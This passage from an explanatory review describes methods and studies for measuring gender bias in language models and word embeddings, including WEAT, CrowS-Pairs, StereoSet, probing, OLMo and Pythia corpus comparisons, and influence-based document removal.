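"He" is six times as probable as "she" in the sentence about a programmer, but it was already twice as probable without the job. The word "programmer" accounts for the remaining factor of three, or 1.10 as a natural log. This log ratio has the same form as the PMI difference used on text, with the model's probabilities in place of counts.

Kurita and colleagues ran five standard WEAT comparisons on BERT, three of them about gender. The cosine version showed no significant associations at the 1% level, whereas the fill-in-the-blank score showed a significant association in all five. The researchers then scored lists of job titles, skills and adjectives. BERT associated 88.5% of well-paid job titles more strongly with "he" than with "she", but also 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative ones. Because the score links most adjectives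 to "he", whether positive or negative, it probably reflects something general about the template as well as the meaning of the words.

Another blank-filling test, DisCo, hides the end of the sentence. The researcher puts a female or male name at the start of "___ likes to ___", keeps the model's three most probable endings, and counts how many differ by gender. This measures whether the predictions change, but not whether the change is stereotyped.

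In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) used another score of this family, based on the probabilities of gendered words in sentences about professions. The basic version of BERT scored 1.27 with "he" and "she" but 2.51 with "his" and "her", so changing the pronoun's grammatical form nearly doubled the measured bias.

### Comparing whole sentences

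Templates are short and artificial. Two widely used test sets, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain sentences written by crowdworkers instead.

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including gender. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify the group. An invented example is "She was too emotional to lead the team" and "He was too emotional to lead the team".

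The scoring program hides the shared words ("was", "too", "emotional" and so on) one at a time. It records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each hidden word and adds up the results. It never hides "she" or "he", because a model might prefer the second sentence merely because "he" is a more common word. In symbols, *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) gives the score of a sentence as

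score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | the other shared words, M)

where uᵢ is the hidden word and M stands for the words that differ between the sentences. If the "she" sentence scored −14.2 and the "he" sentence −14.9, the log-probability difference would be 0.7. The shared words would be about twice as probable (e^0.7) in the sentence about a woman.

The final result, however, does not depend on the size of these differences. It is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher score, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 7. A model with no preference should get 50, but chance can shift the result. In a category with 250 pairs, a model that chose at random would score between 44 and 56 in 95% of tests.

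StereoSet usually keeps the group the same and changes what the sentence says about it. Each item has a stereotyped version, an anti-stereotyped version and an unrelated version. The unrelated version tests whether the model prefers sentences that make sense. A combined score is higher for models that prefer such sentences without favouring stereotypes.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) read samples of 100 items from each test set and found problems in nearly all of them. The title refers to an item that was supposed to test a racial stereotype but began with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon. Another item compares "caring" and "mean" as descriptions of a mother. It cannot detect the harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it never mentions a father.

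Only 3% of the sampled CrowS-Pairs items were free of the problems on the team's list, compared with 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence items and 0% of its items in which the model chooses a following sentence. The standard was strict, since a spelling mistake could disqualify an item. But when the team also accepted items with only basic faults of this kind, the totals rose only to between 7% and 10%, so better proofreading would not have fixed most of the items.

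Blodgett and colleagues also question the target score of 50. Nobody chose the pairs so that an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence in exactly half of them, and in some pairs the anti-stereotype is worse than the stereotype. Holding "she" and "he" fixed also hides any general preference for sentences about men.

These test sets are still in use. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's overall StereoSet score can improve because the model does better on the kinds of bias with the most items, even if its bias about gender or religion stays the same. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses both sets, cautions that a model may be biased in ways that neither covers.

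### Probing

Probing tests whether a classifier can predict gender from the numbers inside a model. Researchers might take 10,000 biographies, delete the names and pronouns, run each text through BERT and save the 768 numbers that represent it. They would then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict each person's gender from those numbers, and test it on biographies it had not seen. If half the people were women, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 85% would show that the numbers contain a good deal of information about gender.

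The gender direction already allows a crude version of this. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowdworkers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and classified each one by whether its embedding was closer to "she" or "he". This was right for 92% of those words and for 89% of stereotyped words, such as "sewing" and "football".

A trained classifier, or probe, can find patterns that a single direction misses. Schröder and colleagues describe work by Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who found that a classifier could still sort words into their original stereotyped groups after debiasing had removed the gender direction. But Schröder and colleagues point out that the groups might differ in ways other than gender. If most of the "female" words are about care and most of the "male" ones are about machinery, a probe could separate them by topic, and the result could be mistaken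 for evidence of gender.

High probe accuracy isn't necessarily a fault in the model, which has to distinguish "she" from "he" to understand a paragraph with two people in it. Accuracy also depends partly on how powerful the probe is and how many examples it gets, because the probe itself learns. High accuracy shows only that information about gender is available in the model, and another classifier built on the same model might not use it at all.

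### Measuring what the model writes

Researchers who can use a model only through a website or a paid service usually cannot see its embeddings and often cannot see its probabilities, but they can still study the text it writes. Gnadt and colleagues did this in their German study, whose models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Besides calculating word ratios, they used 457 prompts that mention a stereotyped trait but no gender, such as a request to describe someone who works on a construction site, and checked whether the model described a woman or a man.

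Counting words in text that a model generates blurs the distinction between corpus-level and model-level measures. Once a model has written 2,000 stories, the stories are a corpus, and a researcher can apply the same formula to them as to Wikipedia. The difference is where the text came from. The results describe the model only under the prompts and settings that produced the stories, and they are subject to every weakness of counting, including ignored negation and words too rare to measure.

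A more controlled approach is to ask questions that have no answer. Gnadt and colleagues adapted an English test set called BBQ, which describes a situation involving a woman and a man and then asks, for instance, whose job is suffering because of family obligations. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that name someone − 1)

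Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It says "unknown" 80 times, names the stereotyped person 14 times, and names the other person 6 times. Its score is 0.2 × (2 × 14/20 − 1), or 0.08. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer.

All eight models favoured stereotyped answers, with bias scores of up to 0.14 and accuracy between 0.35 and 0.93. The formula multiplies by the error rate, so a model that rarely guesses can score close to zero even if every guess follows the stereotype. The score is therefore better suited to estimating how often users will see a stereotype than to finding out what the model has learned.

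The method also depends on software that reads the answers. When the software could not recognize how one model had phrased a reply, it recorded the reply as "unknown". This made the model look more accurate than it was on questions the text did not answer, and less accurate on questions the text did answer.

### Word frequency

If a bias score reflects how a corpus uses a word, destroying the word's contexts should make the score disappear. Valentini and colleagues tested this on the April 2021 English Wikipedia (about 1.7 billion words). They first trained word2vec and GloVe embeddings on the original text and gave every word a WEAT-style gender score. Very common words scored as male on average with both methods, and less common words tended to score as female with GloVe.

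The tendency of more common words to score as more male might have been a real feature of Wikipedia. To find out, the team moved all the words to random positions, so that each kept its frequency but lost its usual neighbours. They made five shuffled versions, trained new embeddings on each and averaged the scores. The shuffled text had no gender bias in its contexts, but more common words still scored as more male, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences.

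The likely cause is that embeddings encode word frequency as well as meaning. "He" appears 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, so common words may end up closer to "he" just because "he" is also common. A frequent job title such as "manager" could therefore score as more male than a rare one such as "phlebotomist", even if Wikipedia describes the people who do those jobs in the same way.

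PMI scores showed no clear dependence on frequency, including in the shuffled text, but they leaned slightly male at all frequencies and varied widely for rare words. The experiment covered only word2vec and GloVe at their default settings, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in BERT or newer models. Comparing words of similar frequency would reduce the problem.

### Short word lists

The permutation test in the worked example could not have given a p-value below 0.17, however biased the embeddings were, because four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways. The same limit applies to any short list:

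| Words in each target list | Possible splits | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |

With four words per list, a test can never give a result that is significant at the 1% level. With five, the result is significant only if the real split is the most extreme or second most extreme of the 252 possible splits.

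Kurita and colleagues encountered this problem when they dropped test words that were missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five African American names in one WEAT comparison. The effect size on GloVe was still large, at 1.01, but it was no longer statistically significant. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had used much longer lists of names and found an effect size of 1.41, with a p-value below 0.00000001.

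But short lists don't fully explain why WEAT found no associations in BERT. Kurita and colleagues ran the same shortened lists on GloVe, and three of the five comparisons were significant. The fill-in-the-blank results suggest that BERT probably does have these associations, so either cosine similarities between its embeddings don't measure them well or the team's method of extracting the embeddings lost them.

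The choice of words can also skew the results. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and Schröder and colleagues add that it underestimates bias under some conditions. Later experiments found that a handful of training documents can change a WEAT score considerably. Some embedding results are more robust. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* reports the same pattern with a second set of embeddings, with embeddings trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, and after dropping each word from its lists in turn, a combination of checks that few studies make.

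### Wording, and disagreement among measures

Changing the sentences around a word can affect measured bias as much as changing the model. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) compared template sentences with Reddit comments. On one association test, which was not about gender, the model OPT had an effect size of 1.37 with templates and 0.29 with Reddit comments, while BERT's fell only from 0.93 to 0.61. OPT therefore looked more biased than BERT with templates but less biased with Reddit comments.

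Delobelle and colleagues surveyed the bias measures then available for models such as BERT and tested how well they agreed. Many were incompatible, and the results depended heavily on the templates, word lists and method of extracting embeddings. A team that reports a low bias score might have got a high one from a different measure, so a single score is weak evidence of whether a model is biased.

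Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding embedding-based measures and testing the finished application instead, partly because it is doubtful whether the scores predict how an application will treat people. Schröder and colleagues disagree, because a test of a finished classifier mixes the bias of the embeddings with whatever the classifier learned from its task corpus, so it cannot show which of them needs repair. Some applications, such as programs that group similar documents, also use cosines directly, so any skew in the cosines is a skew in their results.

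## Whether models reproduce the gender patterns counted in their training text

Testing whether a model reproduces the gender patterns in its training text requires access to both the model and the text. Studies with access to both have mostly found that occupations fall in roughly the same order, from most male to most female, in the model as in the text. Their results differ on whether the gender skew is as strong in the model as in the text. Later training can also shift the model's output in a direction that word counts would not predict.

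### Why counts and embeddings should agree

For one popular method, the link between counts and embeddings is mathematical. Levy and Goldberg (2014) proved this in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* for skip-gram with negative sampling, a version of word2vec. The method gives every word two embeddings, one (w) for when it is the word under study and one (c) for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the training program adds k random pairs. It then adjusts the embeddings so that w · c is high for real pairs and low for random ones. If the embeddings are long enough, the best solution is

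w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Writing this once with "she" as the neighbour and once with "he", then subtracting, removes log k:

w · c(she) − w · c(he) = PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he)

The right-hand side is the PMI bias score that researchers compute from text, so in this ideal case the model-level and corpus-level measures are equal.

Real embeddings only approximate the ideal because 300 numbers per word cannot store a separate PMI for every pair. Training has to compress the table, which brings in the indirect associations described earlier. The usual bias scores move further from the ideal because they compare the w embeddings of "nurse" and "she" instead of pairing a w with a c. GloVe uses another formula but also fits its embeddings to co-occurrence counts. No equally simple formula exists for BERT or GPT models.

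Valentini and colleagues found that PMI, skip-gram and GloVe scores from Wikipedia correlated with the percentage of women in each occupation at 0.69, 0.71 and 0.71 respectively. The three measures could still disagree about individual words, because a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half the variation (0.7² = 0.49). For example, PMI might make librarians look too female and dentists too male, while GloVe does the reverse. From these correlations alone, the correlation between PMI and GloVe scores could be anything from −0.02 to almost 1.

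### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) directly compared a larger model, OLMo 7B, with its pretraining corpus, Dolma. OLMo 7B is an early model in the Allen Institute's open series, and Dolma contains about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For each of 220 occupations, they drew 100,000 Dolma documents that mention the job and counted the female and male words in sentences containing the job title.

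To measure the model, the researchers gave it 23 openings per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and had it write 50 continuations of each under four sampling settings. This produced about a million texts. They counted a text as female if it contained female words and no male ones, and as male if it contained male words and no female ones. They discarded texts with both or neither.

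Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in Dolma. "Homemaker" was the most female, at 84.8% female. OLMo's percentages correlated strongly with Dolma's across prompts and sampling settings, so the model largely reproduced the corpus's ordering of occupations.

A correlation ignores the overall level, however. If a model made every occupation 20 points more male than its training text, the correlation would still be perfect. Thaler and colleagues therefore also subtracted each occupation's female percentage in Dolma from its percentage in the model's output. They did the same for two later versions of OLMo. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) had trained the first on example instructions and answers. The second, called Instruct, had also learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The table shows the average change in percentage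 points for some groups of jobs:

| Occupations | Original OLMo | After SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.70 | +5.47 | +24.41 |
| Installation and repair | −14.10 | −3.35 | +7.13 |
| Personal care | −5.63 | +3.41 | +18.20 |
| Life and social science | −5.38 | +31.62 | +51.78 |
| Cleaning | +2.69 | +11.17 | +29.33 |
| Average, all occupations | −8.52 | +10.53 | +27.12 |

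The first column shows bias amplification, meaning that a model is more lopsided than its training text. The average occupation was 25 points from an even split in Dolma and 35 points in OLMo's output.

Amplification could mean that male jobs become more male and female jobs more female, or that all jobs shift towards one gender. OLMo mostly showed the second pattern, with a shift towards men that included personal care, one of the more female job groups in Dolma. Only cleaning moved towards women.

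Some of the 8.5 points may come from how the team counted. The Dolma figure is a percentage of gendered words, while the OLMo figure is a percentage of texts with words of only one gender. Suppose every text has two gendered words and each has a 30% chance of being female, independently of the other. Then 9% of texts are all female, 49% are all male, and the rest are discarded because they are mixed. The female share of the remaining texts is 9/58, or about 16%, although 30% of the words are female. Pronouns in a real text often refer to the same person, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it would still exaggerate the male lead in most occupations.

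Sampling can also amplify bias. A model that gives "he" a probability of 70% will write "he" every time if the program always picks the most likely word. This effect probably matters little here, because the sampling settings and prompt types together explained less than 3% of the variation in the percentage of women.

### The effect of instruction tuning on OLMo

Instruction tuning reversed the overall tilt. Thaler and colleagues looked for the cause in the tuning data. In the example instructions and answers, 61% of the gendered words used with occupations were male and 39% female, a more even balance than in Dolma. In the paired answers, the male surplus was 12.8% in the better answers and 20.4% in the worse ones.

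These counts match the direction of the model's change but don't predict its final gender balance. Both datasets still contained more male words than female ones, yet the Instruct version described women in most occupations. The training method may explain part of this. It rewards the model for moving away from the worse answer and towards the better one, so if the better answers mention women more, the model can overshoot the balance found in either set.

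The prompts also differed between the original model, which continued an unfinished sentence, and the tuned models, which answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Some of the difference between the columns could come from the wording of the prompts.

Tuning weakened the correlation with Dolma to moderate or low, but it did not eliminate the old stereotypes, as the small gains in repair work show. A measure of imbalance also needs a direction. Dolma leaned towards men and the Instruct version's output leaned towards women, yet the average occupation was 25 points from an even split in both.

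### When the match appears

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The checkpoints came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older open series trained on the Pile. The tests, StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, cover race, religion and other characteristics as well as gender.

For each test item, the team computed a PMI difference from a sample of the model's own pretraining corpus. In an item about a girl, this might be the PMI of "girl" and "gentle" minus the PMI of "girl" and "tough", counted within 40 words on either side. They then checked whether the model preferred the stereotyped sentence more strongly on items with larger differences. They used a partial Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw scores, and removed the part that word frequency and sentence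 length can predict.

Untrained models showed no positive correlation, but from training step 2,000 onwards the correlation was consistently significant on both tests and for both models. Step 2,000 is about 0.1% of the way through pretraining for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters, and 1.4% for the Pythia model of the same size. In OLMo 2, the correlation rose sharply early and then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models were learning to predict ordinary text during the same early period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are frequent word patterns like any others, and that a model picks them up as part of learning the language.

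The result is good evidence that the corpus and the model are related, but with about 2,000 items, a correlation of only 0.05 would be statistically significant. The counts could therefore explain very little about the model's preference on any single item. The correlations were positive and significant for most types of bias, so the result didn't depend on one type alone.

The gender scores need a separate look. This table gives the percentage of CrowS-Pairs items on which each model preferred the stereotyped sentence:

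| Model | All items | Gender items |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters), untrained | 46.1 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2, end of pretraining | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| OLMo 2, after post-training | 59.7 | 65.6 |
| Pythia (1 billion parameters), untrained | 43.6 | 57.8 |
| Pythia, end of pretraining | 55.9 | 58.4 |

Before training, both models scored well above 50 on gender, although their weights were random and could not encode a stereotype. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so which sentence gets the higher probability depends on accidents such as how the words split into tokens. Pythia's gender score rose by 0.6 points over all of pretraining, or two of the 320 gender items, so this test shows little sign that Pythia learned gender bias from the Pile. OLMo 2's score rose more, but nearly half of its final distance from 50 was there before training.

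### The same text with different results

Yahia and colleagues tested whether models trained on the same corpus get the same bias score, as they would if the corpus alone determined bias. They compared ten Pythia models, each with 410 million parameters. The models had the same design and training text but different random seeds, which set a model's starting parameter values and the order in which it processes the text.

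They compared these with 25 models of one billion parameters from a project called DataDecide, which kept the design fixed and changed the mix of training data. The ranges of gender scores, in percent, overlap heavily:

| Test | Ten seeds, same text | 25 mixes of text |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 56.9 to 61.3 | 55.0 to 66.6 |
| StereoSet, gender | 62.8 to 67.5 | 64.3 to 69.8 |

On CrowS-Pairs, scores varied about twice as much across training texts as across seeds (standard deviations of 2.8 and 1.3 points). On StereoSet, they varied only slightly more across texts (1.7 and 1.4). The two sets of models differ in size, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a gap of two or three points between models trained on different corpora could be due to the seed.

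Scores for some types of bias varied far more. On CrowS-Pairs, scores for physical appearance differed by 19.4 points among the ten seeds, though that category has only 72 items.

Five of the DataDecide models used different proportions of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages. Their scores cover all types of bias:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
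| 0% | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| 25% | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| 50% | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| 75% | 58.6 | 63.5 |
| 100% | 59.2 | 61.9 |

The CrowS-Pairs scores rise steadily, but the StereoSet scores go up, down, up and down again, and the 75% mixture scores higher than either corpus alone. Bias scores based on word counts wouldn't normally show this second pattern, because if two corpora mention women and men in similar proportions, a word's score in a mixture falls between its scores in the two corpora.

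Yahia and colleagues take the StereoSet pattern as a sign that mixing datasets has effects one cannot predict from the individual datasets. Chance is a simpler explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the highest score (61.4 to 65.5) includes the score for pure DCLM-Baseline, and each mixture was tested with only one seed.

Other changes to the data also had inconsistent effects. Removing Reddit posts from Dolma brought gender scores closer to 50 on both tests, but the two tests' race scores moved in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

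### More women than the tuning data would suggest

OLMo 3 shows the clearest mismatch between word counts and a model's output. Gadhia and colleagues prompted it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender, then used a classifier to label each worker's gender in the stories. They did this after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferred answers, and after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

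Each stage raised the odds of a female worker compared with the pretrained model:

| Stage | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the pretrained model wrote about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

The last column is only illustrative because the actual starting percentage differed by occupation. Most of the shift had happened by the end of SFT. The three intervals overlap heavily, so the later increases are less certain than the first.

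Female words outnumber male ones in the SFT data by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appear there mainly with men. Matching the overall word balance would move a model from even odds to an odds ratio of 1.08, while following the occupation counts would move it towards men for most jobs. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the shift.

The model may still reflect its training data despite the mismatch. The classifier that labelled occupations in the SFT data was run on the users' requests, but this kind of fine-tuning normally teaches a model to produce the answers, which might associate these jobs with women more often than the requests do. The team also didn't count words in the data for the last two stages. As with the earlier OLMo, the prompt for the pretrained model was worded differently from the prompt for the tuned ones, which could explain part of the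 jump at SFT.

Occupation still mattered much more than training stage. The odds that a worker was female were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. As with the earlier OLMo, post-training increased the number of women overall but did not remove the stereotyped order of jobs.

The pretrained OLMo 3 already described women more often than US labour figures would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations tested, while the pretrained OLMo 7B had leaned towards men. The prompts may be partly responsible, because the one for OLMo 3 invited the model to fill in details such as name, gender and ethnicity.

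These results can be consistent with Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training changes bias very little, because the two teams measured different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made sentences, and found that post-training changed the average preference for gender stereotypes by +8.1% in OLMo 2, +2.2% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and −0.4% in Meta's Llama 3.2. They also copied internal states from the pretrained version of each model into the tuned version, and vice versa, which made almost no difference to those preferences. Gadhia and colleagues examined stories that the models wrote on request. A model may keep the word associations it learned in pretraining and still learn to write about women when asked for a story.

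### Speech translation and the frequency of each word

Translation can show whether a model reproduces the gender patterns of its training text in single words. In Italian, a woman who says "I have become a student" uses "diventata" and a man uses "diventato", so a system translating from English has to use one form or the other. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose older systems trained on a single public dataset so that they could count how often each form appeared in it.

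The masculine form made up 68% to 71% of occurrences in the average pair. If the main system had simply learned the commoner form of each word, it would nearly always have produced that form. Its actual choices were:

| Language | Feminine choices that were the rarer form | Masculine choices that were the commoner form | All choices that were the commoner form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 173 of 197 | 221 of 243 | 56% |
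| French | 130 of 152 | 187 of 203 | 59% |
| Italian | 140 of 152 | 192 of 205 | 57% |

So the system did not always choose the form of a term that was more common in its training text. But it also had information from the speaker's voice. It used the correct form for 77% to 81% of feminine terms and 91% to 94% of masculine ones, so many of the less common forms it chose were correct translations.

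The team replaced the processed audio with zeros to test the system without the voice. The preference for masculine forms rose to between 74% and 81%, higher than in the training data. The masculine form "diventato" had a 57% share in the training data, but the system gave it a probability of 85% without audio. Given a recording of a woman, the system gave the feminine form "diventata" a probability of 99%.

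Conti and colleagues conclude that the system learned a general rule that masculine forms are more common, and did not memorize the balance for each word. That would resemble the overall shift towards men in OLMo 7B. But it is unclear how closely the system follows the balance for individual words without audio, because the results without audio are averages and the table comes from tests with audio.

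A second set of systems, trained on the same data but designed differently, did not exaggerate the masculine surplus as the first system had. Without audio, their average masculine preference was 63% to 64%, lower than in the data. They were also worse at using the voice, and got only 39% to 50% of feminine terms right.

### Kitchens, garages and a substitute corpus

Su and colleagues tested whether models associate places with gender. They asked six models released between 2022 and 2024 whether men or women were more likely to be in each of 62 urban spaces, and repeated each question 30 times. The number of spaces that a model associated with one gender to a statistically significant degree ranged from 32 for a DeepSeek model to all 62 for Microsoft's Phi-3. GPT-4 declined to answer about a quarter of the time, but its answers were otherwise consistent.

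The models did not generally reproduce the pattern that the team had counted in the C4 web corpus, where words for women were associated more with private spaces. When the team examined the probabilities of the two answers, only Phi-3 clearly favoured women across private spaces, and GPT-3.5 slightly favoured men. The associations varied by space, with kitchens, children's rooms and walk-in closets linked to women, and garages, game rooms and yards to men, although all six are private. The models agreed fairly well with one another, with an average correlation above 0.6.

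This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the OLMo or translation results, because C4 is a substitute for the models' actual training data. The corpus and model results also describe different things. Women could lead in private spaces overall because of a few strong associations, such as kitchens, even if men lead in other private spaces.

Su and colleagues also report that the models' associations are much stronger than real differences in who uses these spaces. The form of the question makes this likely. If women make up 55% of the people in a place, "women" is the right answer to "who is more likely to be there?", so a model that had learned the proportion accurately would still answer "women" 30 times out of 30.

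### What a correlation can show

Because a model learns from its training text and doesn't influence it, a correlation between gender patterns in the two is better evidence of causation than most correlations are. But the correlation doesn't show which feature of the text produced the pattern in the model. A corpus with many sentences that put "nurse" near "she" probably also has stories about female nurses, remarks that nursing is women's work and jokes about male nurses. Any of these could lead a model to associate nursing with women, and a corpus with more of one tends to have more of the others.

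The correlation also doesn't show that OLMo's own training corpus was responsible. English texts have much in common, so OLMo's scores might correlate almost as well with counts from a corpus it wasn't trained on. Comparing a model's scores with counts from both its own corpus and another one would help. A more direct test is to change the training text and retrain the model.

Outsiders cannot compare most leading models with their training text, because the developers do not disclose their pretraining data. Much of the evidence therefore comes from OLMo and Pythia, which are small by current standards. The largest model that Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. Thaler and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar biases in undisclosed corpora, and that seems likely, since those corpora probably also contain a great deal of web text. It is riskier to assume that the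 finished models have similar biases, because post-training moved OLMo 7B's output much further than pretraining had, and companies seldom publish their post-training data either.

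## What happens to a model when its training text is changed

Researchers can test whether training text causes a model's bias by editing the text, retraining the model and measuring the bias again. The edit should be narrow, because models trained on different mixtures of web data, such as the DataDecide models, differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered. In the experiments below, researchers deleted chosen documents, swapped pronouns, or wrote sentences in which they controlled how often each job appeared with "he".

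### How much bias one document adds

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) estimated how much each document in a corpus contributes to the bias of embeddings trained on it. They defined the differential bias of a document p as

differential bias of p = B(w) − B(w̃)

The differential bias of p, a part of the corpus, is B(w) − B(w̃), where B is any bias score, w is the embeddings trained on the whole corpus, and w̃ is the embeddings trained on the corpus without p. If the score is 1.14 with an article and 1.13 without it, the article's differential bias is 0.01. A negative value means that removing the article would raise the score.

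Their main score was a WEAT effect size with eight words in each list. A positive score means that science words are closer to male words, relative to female words, than arts words are. GloVe embeddings scored 0.96 on average when trained on 29,344 Simple English Wikipedia articles, and 1.14 when trained on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

Measuring differential bias directly would require a separate retraining for every article. The team estimated it instead with influence functions, a statistical technique for predicting how a model's parameters would shift if a little of its training data changed:

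1. Train GloVe once on the full corpus.
2. Subtract one article's co-occurrence counts from the corpus totals.
3. For each WEAT word in the article, estimate its embedding under the new counts.
4. Recalculate WEAT with the estimated embeddings and subtract the result from the original score.

Step 3 uses the formula

new w ≈ old w − H⁻¹ × (change in g)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how the counts would shift the word's embedding, and H is the Hessian, which measures how strongly the word's co-occurrences keep the embedding from moving. Like word2vec, GloVe has a second set of embeddings for neighbouring words. The team treated these as fixed, so it could solve for each word separately.

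To check the estimates, the team removed articles and retrained. Removing one article changes the score less than chance variation between training runs does, so they removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles and trained five new embeddings for each set. They did this for both corpora, and for a second WEAT about musical instruments and weapons. The predicted and actual scores matched closely in every case (r² of at least 0.985). Of the 40 sets chosen for their large predicted effects, 38 changed the score significantly. Only 2 of 36 random sets did, about as many as chance would produce. The method underestimated the change when a removal reversed the bias, but still ranked the sets correctly.

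### Choosing articles by counts or by influence

Word counts are simpler than influence estimates, so the team tested whether the counts identified the same articles. They made a table of positive PMI scores, with negative values set to zero, and applied WEAT to it as if each word's row were its embedding. For 2,000 random sets of words from the *New York Times*, the count-based scores were clearly related to the GloVe scores (r² = 0.725). Scores from word2vec were only somewhat more closely related to GloVe's (r² = 0.803).

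The team then used each method to pick the Simple Wikipedia articles that added most to the bias, removed them and retrained GloVe. The table shows the change in the WEAT score:

| Articles removed | Picked by counts | Picked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed, and science words became the more female ones. The 4% fall could be chance, because scores varied by about 16% between runs on unchanged text, and averaging ten runs still leaves an uncertainty of about 5%. With larger sets, the counts clearly worked, but less well than the influence estimates.

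Two measures can agree fairly well on how biased a set of words is and still point to different documents as the source of the bias. Someone who used counts to decide which articles to remove from a corpus would delete many that have little effect on the model.

The comparison gives the influence method an advantage, because Brunet and colleagues designed it for GloVe and then tested both methods on GloVe. But removing the 10,000 *New York Times* articles that the method identified as adding most to GloVe's bias, less than 1% of the corpus, also cut word2vec's bias score from 1.35 to 0.11. Neither the GloVe nor the word2vec embeddings became noticeably worse at word analogies, a standard test of quality.

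### Articles without the test words

The team read the 50 most influential *New York Times* articles for the science and arts test. Most of the articles' effects made intuitive sense. Obituaries of male astronomers increased the bias, as did a list of new members of an academy of sciences, almost all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. The exceptions included an events guide that increased the bias even though it mentioned a women's science group.

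Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words on the WEAT lists, only synonyms of them, along with some of the male or female words. A count of how often "physics" appears near "he" would miss these articles.

They can affect the score through the indirect (second-order) associations described earlier. For example, an article in which "he" often appears near "laboratory" can move "he" closer to "physics", which probably appears near "laboratory" elsewhere in the corpus. The retraining experiments show that such associations can cause bias in a model.

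However, indirect associations don't fully explain why the count-based method did worse. Two rows of a PMI table are also similar when their words share neighbours, so that method could detect some indirect associations too.

### Reversing a score with 0.07% of the articles

Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the WEAT score. Much of this effect comes from the way WEAT works, so the result doesn't show that those few articles were responsible for most of the newspaper's gender bias.

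Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" was the rarest word on the science list, and "hers" was the rarest on the female list. Among the science and arts words, rarer words tended to move further when articles were removed, and the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for most of the variation in how far it moved (r² = 0.828).

Removing an article can move a rare word's embedding more than a common word's because the influence formula divides by H, a sum over all of a word's co-occurrences that is large for common words and small for rare ones. Suppose each embedding is a single number and removing an article changes the pull on a word by 1. A common word with an H of 200 would move by 0.005, and a rare word with an H of 2 would move by 0.5.

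WEAT gives every word on a list equal weight, so "astronomy" counts as much as "science" even though far fewer articles determine its embedding. Somebody could therefore lower the score by deleting some articles about male astronomers, without changing the coverage of physicists and chemists. Brunet and colleagues call this a vulnerability to exploitation. Even without manipulation, a small change in the corpus can look like a large change in bias. A sensible precaution would be to repeat the test with other science words after any clean-up, and to leave out words that are rare in the corpus.

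### Swapping pronouns at the end of training

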